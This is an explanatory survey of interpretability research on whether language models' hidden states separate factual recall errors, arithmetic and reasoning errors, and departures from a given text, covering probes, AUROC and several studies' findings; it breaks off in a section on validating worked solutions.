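# Do language models internally distinguish recall errors, reasoning errors and departures from a given text?

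## What are the three kinds of error, and what would count as telling them apart?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses its weights, which are billions of numbers fixed by training, and the prompt, which is the text a user gives it. The model may give a false date, add up a column of figures wrongly, or contradict the document it is meant to summarise. Researchers often call all of these errors hallucinations.

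One way to catch such errors is to record the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer and train a small classifier on them to tell right answers from wrong ones. Such classifiers do clearly better than guessing on the kind of question they were trained on. It is much less clear whether one internal signal marks every kind of error or each kind has its own signal. The answer determines whether a single error monitor could cover everything a model does.

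### One company report, three wrong answers

Suppose the prompt contains this short (and invented) company report:

> Parna Optics, an instrument maker in Estonia, reports its revenue in euros. Revenue in the four quarters came to 18, 23, 27 and 34 million. At the end of the year the company had 640 employees.

| Question | What the answer requires | Right answer | Wrong answer | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
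| In what year did Estonia adopt the euro? | A fact from outside the report | 2011 | 2009 | Recall error |
| What was revenue for the whole year? | A sum over four figures in the report | 102 million | 92 million | Reasoning error |
| How many employees did the company have? | A detail stated in the report | 640 | 460 | Context-unfaithful error |

A recall error is a false answer to a question that the model must answer from facts stored in its weights. Here the model gave a related fact instead of the right one, since 2009 is the year Slovakia adopted the euro. A reasoning error is a wrong result caused by a faulty step in a calculation or chain of inference. Here the model had all four figures right but failed to carry a ten. A context-unfaithful error is an output that contradicts a text in the prompt or that the text does not support.

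The definitions can overlap. A total of 92 million also contradicts the company report, whose figures add up to 102 million, so it could be classed as context-unfaithful. It seems best to classify an error by its first faulty step. Suppose the model answers 99 million, and its working reads 18 + 23 + 24 + 34. The addition is correct, but the third figure should be 27, so this error is context-unfaithful. Without the working, nobody could tell it from a slip in arithmetic, and a dataset that grades only final answers will mix the two.

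An answer can also be true but unfaithful to the given text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. Asked where the games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris. A perfect fact-checker would accept that answer and a perfect faithfulness checker would reject it, so a single "correct" label can't represent both truth and faithfulness.

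### The usual vocabulary

Two pairs of terms dominate the literature: factuality and faithfulness, and intrinsic and extrinsic. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a factuality hallucination as a false claim, whatever the input, and a faithfulness hallucination as an output inconsistent with the source, whether or not it is true. Bang and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it conflicts with the input and extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data. Context-unfaithful errors are faithfulness errors and intrinsic. Recall errors are factuality errors and mostly extrinsic. An exception occurs when a model whose training data ended in 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. The answer is false but agrees with the training data, and Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination.

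Reasoning errors have no settled place in this scheme. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) classes a wrong arithmetic step under "logical inconsistencies". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates intrinsic hallucination with a counting mistake, the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) asks models to fill in figures blanked out of real annual reports. Some of the figures appear in a single table cell, while others have to be calculated from three or more quantities. *FAITH* counts every failure as intrinsic hallucination, so it would put the 460 employees and the 92 million in the same category.

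Other schemes classify errors differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) sorts confident wrong answers by whether some rephrasing of the question produces the right one, which splits recall errors into two groups. According to *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025), published schemes in clinical work list lack of knowledge and incorrect reasoning as independent types, even though the first often leads to the second. Two studies of "hallucination detection" may therefore report different results partly because they counted different things as hallucinations, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out for benchmarks.

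*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes the categories researchers choose for sorting failures from the underlying failure modes, which nobody observes directly. Recall, reasoning and context-unfaithful errors are categories that researchers chose, and they may or may not match three different ways in which a model fails.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token by a list of numbers, called the token's hidden state. The next layer computes a new list for each token from that token's current list and the lists of the tokens before it. Each list has 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2b-it, one of the small models examined in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026).

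A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label, here correct or incorrect, from hidden states. Researchers put thousands of questions to a model, save the hidden state at one chosen layer and token for each, and grade the answers. They fit the probe on some of the questions and test it on the rest. The most common kind, the linear probe, computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

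Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b is a constant, and the sigmoid converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. This number, p, is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, which can be called the correctness direction because the probe separates correct from incorrect cases along it. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a simpler method to find such a direction. They average the hidden states for questions the model got right, average those for questions it got wrong, and take the difference between the two averages as w.

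*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps its probes linear because a more powerful classifier might learn to solve the task by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model. However, a linear probe misses any signal that does not lie along one direction. Even a successful probe shows only that hidden states contain some information, not whether the model uses it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes this limit, which matters for everything that follows.

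### Scoring a probe and comparing two

The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Suppose a probe assigns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three wrong answers, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two right ones. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the probe tends to score right answers above wrong ones.

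AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off between "flag" and "pass", and a detector can't raise its AUROC by always predicting the more common outcome. In one experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, only 17% of cases were successes, so a detector that always predicted failure would have been 83% accurate but would have had an AUROC of 0.5.

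If a probe's scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC equals Φ(s/√2), where s is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses this textbook result. One standard deviation of separation gives an AUROC of 0.76, and two give 0.92. The curves still overlap heavily at 0.76, which is a respectable score in this literature.

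If a probe for recall errors and a probe for reasoning errors have nearly the same direction w, that looks like evidence for a common signal. The standard way to measure how similar two directions u and v are is cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), where |u| is the length of u. It equals 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

Cosine similarity can mislead badly. Take hidden states of only two numbers, with probe directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look almost opposed. Suppose the standard deviation across the data is 1 for the first number and only 0.1 for the second. Then both probes mostly respond to the first number, and they rank most cases alike. Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by including the data's covariance matrix in the product, which weights each dimension by how much the data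 vary along it. In this example it is about +0.83.

Real hidden states are lopsided in this way. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its data effectively occupy fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions in Llama-3.3-70B. So a low unweighted cosine between two probes is weak evidence that a model keeps two separate signals. The weighted cosine is a better guide, but it requires labelled examples from the second task, and anyone who has those can test the first probe on them directly.

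### True statements, correct answers, and when to read

Two studies can both use linear probes, both report AUROC, and still measure different things. One difference lies in what the label describes.

*Statement truth* is whether a sentence shown to the model is true. To study it, an experimenter feeds the model a sentence such as "Estonia adopted the euro in 2009" and records the hidden states. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) did this and found evidence that sufficiently large models represent the truth of such sentences linearly. *Answer correctness* is whether an answer the model itself produced is right. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) set out to predict this. Its dataset depends on the model, so the same question can be labelled "correct" for one model and "wrong" for another.

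A probe that detects false sentences written by an experimenter may do worse on the model's own false answers, which are harder to detect. When a model's weights hold the right date, the model can compare an experimenter's false sentence with it. But its own false answers come only from cases where recall went wrong, often because the weights did not hold the fact firmly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) therefore treats it as an open empirical question whether probes for statements also work in question answering.

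The gap matters most for reasoning. The statements that Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues collected include a "logical" group, with sentences such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C". If a probe handles both these sentences and geography statements, that is evidence about statement truth in two domains, but the probe has not been tested on a model's own reasoning mistakes, such as an error in addition.

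Some designs fall in between. Bhandari and colleagues let the model answer, append the word "True" or "False" to the answer, and train a probe at that added word to tell whether the verdict fits. Each answer appears with both verdicts, so the probe can't rely on the answer's length or style alone. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) probes whether each option in a multiple-choice question is correct, before the model has picked one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) includes probes trained to predict a digit of the true sum, rather than whether the model's own sum is right.

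Studies also differ in when they read the hidden state. Cencerrado and colleagues read it at the last token of the question, before the model has produced anything. A probe there can only predict whether the model will get the question right. If the model answers the same question with 2011 in one run and 2009 in another, the hidden state at the end of the question is identical in both runs, so no probe there can separate the two answers. Orgad and colleagues raise this objection and prefer to read the hidden state at the exact answer tokens, such as "2009" in a longer sentence.

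In their comparison for Mistral-7b-instruct, AUROC on trivia questions was 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the exact answer. On mathematics it was 0.72 and 0.92. The larger gain on mathematics is what one would expect if the faulty step often happens while the model is writing, as when it fails to carry a ten halfway through a sum. Errors of that kind can also be looked for in the hidden states along the chain of reasoning, which *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) examines.

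Probing later does not always work better, though. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), AUROC for the small model Pythia-1.4B fell from 0.66 just before the first output token to 0.58 four tokens later. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that the signal is strong right after the prompt, dips, and then peaks at the answer. The training labels also matter. According to *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026), a probe trained on graded labels and applied before the answer does about as well as one trained on yes-or-no labels and applied after it.

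Suppose one probe detects recall errors and reads before the answer, while another detects reasoning errors and reads after it. A poor match between them would be hard to interpret, because they differ in both the type of error and the reading position. The reading position alone can affect the result. When Bhandari and colleagues moved their probe from the appended verdict to the last token of the answer, on the same trivia benchmark, it still worked on Gemma-2-2b-it but was near chance on a second model and not significantly above chance on a third.

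### What "distinguish" can mean

Someone who writes that language models internally distinguish recall errors from reasoning errors may be making any of three claims:

- The errors arise from different mechanisms: the wrong date and the lost ten come from different computations in the model.
- A detector for one kind fails on the other.
- The kind of error can itself be read from hidden states: given a wrong answer, a probe can tell which kind it is.

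Each of these can be true without the others, but people easily infer one from another. Most often, they infer a difference in mechanism from a detector's failure. A simple hypothetical example has hidden states of one or two numbers and a detector that has learned to separate wrong from right answers on recall questions only.

| What the hidden state carries | Right recall | Wrong recall | Right sum | Wrong sum | Recall detector on sums | Kind of error readable? |
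|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How hard the question is | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fails (AUROC 0.5) | No |
| A mark for error, and one for the task | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | Works (AUROC 1.0) | Yes |
| A mark for error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Works (AUROC 1.0) | No |

Suppose a detector trained on another kind of error is tested on sums. If hidden states encode only difficulty, and all the sums are hard, the detector fails on sums even though the two kinds of error look exactly alike in the hidden states. If hidden states instead encode separate signals for error and task, the detector works on both kinds of error, and a second probe can still identify the kind. So a detector's failure doesn't imply that a probe can identify the kind of error, or vice versa.

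The table doesn't list mechanisms, and they can't be inferred from the other columns. The shared error signal in the last row might be low confidence in the next token, which could result from either a failed fact lookup or a dropped carry in arithmetic. Errors that one detector catches and no probe can tell apart would then have two different mechanisms.

A detector can also fail even when the mechanism is the same. Suppose wrong answers in one trivia collection happen to be longer than right ones, and the probe has learned length. It will fail on a second collection without that quirk, though every error in both is a recall error. Bhandari and colleagues list three candidate explanations for probes that do not carry over: the probe learned a quirk of its training data, the probe was too simple, or no common signal exists. Only the last is close to a claim about how the model works. Ying,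 Ravfogel and colleagues make a similar point about truth directions. They note that a probe may fail on other domains because training did not find the general direction, and that a probe that works on every domain does not rule out other directions specific to one domain.

Even if a probe can identify the kind of error from a model's hidden states, that doesn't show that each kind has its own mechanism. Suppose one fault, copying the wrong number from the text, produces both the 460 employees and the total of 99 million. The hidden states will still differ because one question asks for a headcount and the other for a sum, and a probe could sort the two errors perfectly on that basis. Testing the probe on correct answers to the same questions would reveal that it had learned to recognise the question rather than the error, because it would sort those answers just as well.

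## What happens inside a model when it misremembers a fact?

Most accounts of recall errors build on earlier work that traced how language models recall facts correctly. Some errors occur when the model has almost nothing stored about the subject. Others come from the same process that produces correct answers, and these are much harder to detect from the model's internal states.

### How a model recalls a fact

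In the unfinished sentence "Estonia adopted the euro in the year", Estonia is the subject, the rest expresses a relation, and the correct continuation is the matching attribute, 2011. The model computes the continuation from the hidden state of the last token, "year", so information about Estonia has to move from the start of the sentence to that token.

Each layer of the model has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and consists of many "heads" that work in parallel and draw on different tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time and can't move anything between tokens. Both parts add their output to the token's hidden state:

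new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) identified what different parts of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, do when the models recall a fact. The study used about 1,200 queries per model, all of which the model completed correctly.

In the early layers, the MLPs add information about the subject to the hidden state of its last token. To see what that state contains, the researchers converted it into a ranking of the model's vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top entries in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off a run of early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same way cut it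 by less than 30%.

Information about the relation reaches the last token separately from information about the subject, and earlier. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the words that express the relation, the probability of the right answer fell by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced it by up to 60%, and this effect occurred in later layers.

Attention then extracts the attribute. For 68% of queries to GPT-2, the final answer was the top-ranked word in the attention output at the last token in at least one layer. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so attention does not just copy whatever is most prominent about the subject. Geva and colleagues found that a single head's weights encoded the link between subject and attribute in 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J.

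### Where recall can break

In an early study of these failures, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) examined which step goes wrong when a model answers incorrectly. They gave tens of thousands of fill-in queries to versions of Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J with 6 to 7 billion weights. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the correct answer was present while the model was enriching the subject. They counted it as present if it ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in the MLP output at the subject's last token, in any layer.

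An error counts as an enrichment failure if the correct answer never ranked high enough at the subject, which left attention nothing to extract. It counts as an extraction failure if the correct answer did rank high enough but attention extracted a different one. For example, answering 2009 for Estonia instead of 2011 would be an extraction failure if 2011 had ranked high enough at "Estonia". Extraction failures made up 78% of errors in Llama-2 and 70% in Pythia, but only 33% in GPT-J.

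An intervention supported the division between enrichment and extraction failures. Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's tokens and kept the noise that made the model rank the right answer higher. They then put individual MLP and attention outputs from the original run back into the noisy run to see which ones brought the error back. These were mostly lower-layer MLP outputs at the subject for enrichment failures, and mostly upper-layer attention outputs just before the answer for extraction failures.

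The two groups also differed in how closely the model associated the subject with each answer, as measured from its input representations of the words. In extraction failures, the subject had a fairly strong association with the right answer (1.17) and a stronger one with the wrong answer (1.69). In enrichment failures, both associations were weak (0.47 and 0.81).

The cutoff between the groups is rough. The top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and a right answer ranked 300th is weak evidence that the model was close to recalling the fact. The evidence on uncertainty is inconsistent. Yu and colleagues write that the models were less certain in enrichment failures, but their average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is slightly higher in extraction failures (4.76 against 4.54).

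### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Enrichment failures tend to involve obscure subjects, so it would help if a model internally marked names it has little information about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a mark with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Each feature is inactive on most inputs, and researchers infer what it represents from the inputs that activate it.

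"Do I Know This Entity?" tested Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and it left out the cases in between. At the last token of the name, some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. The features that best separated known from unknown entities did so for all four types and were in the middle layers. The top unknown-entity feature is active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

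These features influence what the model does. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B declines some questions about unknown entities and makes up answers to others. When the researchers added the unknown-entity feature to its hidden states, it declined nearly all of 100 such questions, as well as a question about a famous player. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals dropped sharply. Adding the known-entity feature had a weaker effect overall, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The additions were very large, about twice the size of the hidden state. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

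The features also affect the recall mechanism. The heads that extract attributes attend more to known names, and adding the unknown-entity feature reduces that attention even for a known name. Familiarity therefore seems to partly control whether extraction happens at all.

A mechanism like this can fail when the model recognizes a name but can't recall the requested fact. In Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default in a conversation, and features for known names and known answers suppress them. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the features for known names and answers were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline instead. When asked about a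 less well-known researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a feature that tracks the answer rather than the name. They read the hidden states of the chat model Gemma 2B just before its answer, using only questions it had not declined. The best feature separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responds to passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This suggests that the feature represents missing information in general, so it would be of little use for detecting errors where nothing seems to be missing.

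### Wrong answers that rest on a learned association

The Karpathy answer was wrong but far from random, since he works on deep learning and the paper is a landmark in that field. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate errors like this one from errors with no basis in a real association. They took facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth from Wikidata, a public database, and had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Each model received 12,293 queries.

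For every wrong answer, they measured how much it depended on the person in question. They ran the query a second time while blocking attention to the person's name, and compared the model's probabilities for the next token with the block (Q) and without it (P). The measure was Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/M(x))

The divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer an *associated hallucination* if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and an *unassociated hallucination* otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

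The threshold is quite strict. It is an average over correct answers, so many correct answers also fall below it, and the unassociated group probably includes errors that depended on the name as much as an ordinary correct answer does. An error labeled associated is only one where the model's output changed a lot without the name, which doesn't establish that the training data linked the person to the wrong answer.

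Cheang and colleagues then disturbed the computation layer by layer at three points: the hidden states of the name, the attention from the last token to the name, and the hidden state of the last token. Correct answers and associated hallucinations responded similarly, while unassociated hallucinations responded far less. The labelling largely guarantees this result for the attention test, as they acknowledge. The name can affect the last token only through attention, so disturbing the name's hidden states nearly repeats the test that produced the labels, although they present both this test and the last-token test as independent support.

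The measurements without any intervention seem more informative. The name's hidden-state vector was about as long in associated hallucinations as in correct answers, but about 5% shorter in the middle layers in unassociated hallucinations. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between last-token states had fallen to about 0.2 within each of the first two groups, but was still about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations, probably because the last token mostly reflects the wording that all such queries share when little information arrives from the name.

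The results by popularity are consistent with this. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the people with the most views, 34% were unassociated hallucinations, 14% were associated ones, and 52% were correct.

The researchers then tested detectors on each kind of hallucination separately. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, and tested it on 200 of each. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B:

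| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

If the scores for right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width, the averages of the two curves are about 2.1 standard deviations apart at 0.93, but only about 0.7 apart at 0.69. In Mistral-7B, the last-token probe scored 0.63 and 0.92.

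Associated hallucinations look like correct recall because the model is recalling something. It enriches its representation of a well-known subject, attention extracts an attribute strongly tied to that subject, and the output probabilities concentrate on that attribute. Cheang and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which really are linked, though Chicago is the wrong answer if the question is where he was born. Nothing in the recall mechanism that Geva and colleagues describe checks whether the extracted attribute is correct.

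The overlap also limited attempts to train the model to decline to answer. After training on unassociated hallucinations, Llama-3-8B declined 82% of new queries of that kind but only 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations. It also declined 29.5% of the queries it had originally got right, so it treated the associated cases much like correct ones. When trained on associated hallucinations, it still declined only 33% of new ones.

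Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. The states do carry some information about truth, since an AUROC of 0.69 is clearly better than guessing. Their best probe read the final layer at the end of the query, before the answer. Orgad and colleagues found a stronger signal at the answer, so probing there might detect more.

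### Errors that come back in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied confident errors by sampling several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens. If a model is guessing, its answers tend to vary. Tan and colleagues compared the model's default answer with 15 random samples and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

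Self-consistent errors do not become rarer as models grow. The researchers compared Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion weights and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

One popular detector, semantic entropy, treats an answer as doubtful when the samples differ in meaning. Across four models and two datasets, its AUROC was 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors and only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors by definition never vary, whereas some correct answers do. The AUROC of probes on hidden states fell less, from 0.86–0.96 on inconsistent errors to 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent ones.

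Those last figures are higher than the 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues got for associated hallucinations, but the comparison is loose because the questions and the definitions of the errors differ. Tan and colleagues also used a different method. They read the hidden state after the answer, chose the best layer and used a small neural network instead of a linear probe, any of which could explain some of the gap. Hidden states still seem to carry a usable signal about some errors that the model makes with complete consistency.

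It isn't clear where these errors come from. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data as a possible cause. If these were the main cause, different models should often make the same errors, but Llama-3.1-70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. The overlap must be low partly because the larger model knows more. The low overlap also means a second model's hidden states can help catch such errors.

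Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, call these errors stubborn and look for a signal outside the hidden states. Their hypothesis is that many different training examples support a true fact, whereas a stubborn error depends on narrow memorisation and is more fragile. They compute a gradient, g, which lists how a small change in each weight of the last layer would affect the model's loss on its own answer. They then add random noise to the input, compute the gradient again as g′, and score the answer as

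S = |g| · (1 − cos(g, g′))

The score is high when the gradient is large and the noise changes its direction a lot. Liew and colleagues tested it on questions that a model had answered consistently in five samples, whether rightly or wrongly. Across two Llama models and three datasets, its AUROC was 0.70–0.78, against 0.58–0.76 for two methods based on hidden states. The advantage varied a lot. With Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, the score reached 0.78 and the better hidden-state method 0.61. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, a version of semantic entropy did almost as well as the score (0.761 against 0.766). Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, so this result is odd for supposedly consistent answers and suggests that the selection let some variation through.

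A more basic problem is that a model may also learn a rare but true fact by rote, and Liew and colleagues expect their method to flag some of these facts as errors. The score seems to measure how well the model's weights support an answer, which is related to whether the answer is true but not the same thing.

### Not knowing, and erring despite knowing

A model can give the same wrong answer every time under one prompt and the right answer under another. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate cases where the model lacks the right answer from cases where it errs despite having it. They asked Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each question six times with a neutral prompt. They counted a model as ignorant if the right answer never appeared and as knowing the answer if it appeared every time, and they left out questions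 with mixed results.

The researchers then put the questions each model had known the answers to into other prompts. The mildest prompt added an instruction to be factual and precise, and the harshest opened with three questions and wrong answers to them. The models now got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the dataset and the prompt. Even with the mildest prompt, they got 4–12% wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the arctic fox when told to be factual and precise.

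The two kinds of error call for different remedies. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer factually regardless of any issues in the text, the models corrected 9–51% of the errors they had made despite knowing the answer, but only 1–3% of those they had made from ignorance. A model that doesn't know the answer would need an outside source or would have to decline to answer.

Hidden states contain some information about whether a model made an error despite knowing the answer or because it didn't know it. A linear classifier sorted cases into these two kinds of error and correct answers with about 50% accuracy for most prompts and 60–70% for the harshest, compared with 33% for guessing.

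It is tempting to equate ignorance with enrichment failures and unassociated hallucinations, and to treat all the other errors as one group too. But each study applies a different test:

| Study | Test applied to a wrong answer | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Did the right answer surface during enrichment? | Extraction failure | Enrichment failure |
| Cheang and colleagues | Did the output depend strongly on the subject? | Associated | Unassociated |
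| Tan and colleagues | Did every sample give the same answer? | Self-consistent | Inconsistent |
| Simhi and colleagues | Does a neutral prompt reliably give the right answer? | Error despite knowledge | Ignorance |

Suppose a model, when asked for the name of a famous singer's father, always gives the name of the singer's manager. The error is associated and self-consistent, but if the model never learned the father's name, it is also an error from ignorance. These studies did not sort the same errors by each other's categories, so how often such combinations occur is unknown.

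### What a signal of recall errors can and cannot register

A model's hidden states are a good guide to whether it has stored much information about a subject and whether its answer drew on that information. When the answer did draw on it, they are a much weaker guide to whether the answer is right. Some of this weaker signal may come from cases where the right answer also surfaced and competed with the wrong one, as in the extraction failures that Yu and colleagues describe, but this is a guess. If the training data thoroughly taught a false or outdated fact, such as that Tokyo is the latest Olympic host, there may be no competing answer and nothing to detect.

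A good overall score can hide this weakness. The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. In the data of Cheang and colleagues, 84% of Llama-3-8B's errors were unassociated. A detector that scored 0.93 on those and performed at chance on the rest would have an overall AUROC of 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.86. That score would suggest a good detector of recall errors, even though the detector might be measuring little more than how obscure a person is.

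Such a detector would also do worst on the subjects people are most likely to ask about. Associated hallucinations made up about 29% of the errors on the most popular people and about 1% of those on the least popular. The detector might also be of little use for reasoning errors, because a sum like 18 + 23 + 27 + 34 contains no unfamiliar name to detect.

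## What happens inside a model when a calculation or a chain of reasoning goes wrong?

Researchers have found that when a model does a short addition, its hidden states just before it writes the result contain information about both the number it is about to write and the correct one. A mismatch between them indicates an error. This signal does not depend on how familiar a name is.

### A single sum

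*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* tested the small model Gemma 2 2B on additions of two three-digit numbers, such as 327 + 471. The researchers trained probes on the model's hidden state at the equals sign. Some probes were trained to predict the first digit of the model's output, where most of its mistakes occur, and others to predict the first digit of the true sum.

The best probes of both types were more than 90% accurate in the last layers. The model got half of the 800 sums wrong, so a probe that detected only the model's output would have matched the true digit about half the time. The hidden states therefore contain information about the right result even when the model writes a wrong one.

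A probe might instead pick up the two numbers being added and do the addition itself. To test this, the researchers trained probes on layer 5 of 26. These could recover the digits of both numbers with 88–100% accuracy, but only probes on much deeper layers could predict the sum. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers contain partial, noisy evidence of the right result, which a probe can refine but the model does not fully use.

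The digits 0 to 9 lie roughly on a circle in the deeper layers. One kind of probe uses this shape. It learns two directions, w₁ and w₂, and converts the angle of the hidden state h between them into a digit:

θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h), digit = 10θ / 2π

It did about as well as a small neural network. A probe that had to place the ten digits in order along a straight line failed at every layer.

The researchers detected errors by checking whether the output probe, which reads the digit the model is about to give, disagreed with the truth probe, which reads the correct digit. For example, if the model is about to answer 698 to 327 + 471, which is 798, the output probe should read 6 and the truth probe 7. Most detectors built this way were over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, as was a network trained directly to classify answers as right or wrong.

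A mismatch between a model's output and the correct digit need not lie along a single correctness direction. An output of 6 is wrong if the correct digit is 7 and right if it is 6, so neither the output nor the correct digit indicates an error by itself. There must be other cues to error too, since the linear probe that Orgad and colleagues applied at the answer also did well on mathematics.

The detectors also worked on sums inside word problems. The researchers had the model solve addition-only problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions, writing each step as an equation. Detectors trained on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly as good as detectors trained on the steps themselves. One detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. When the researchers asked the model to redo the flagged steps, it corrected at most 21 of the 178. A second attempt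 therefore usually fails even when the hidden states indicate the right digit.

### Computing a result without checking it

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) try to explain why models miss such errors. They gave four models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, short word problems with worked solutions and asked each model to judge whether the solution was valid. Some solutions contained a wrong sum (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples), and others gave a wrong final answer after a correct sum (5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples). Three models judged 86–99% of cases correctly, and the weakest, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, about 60%.

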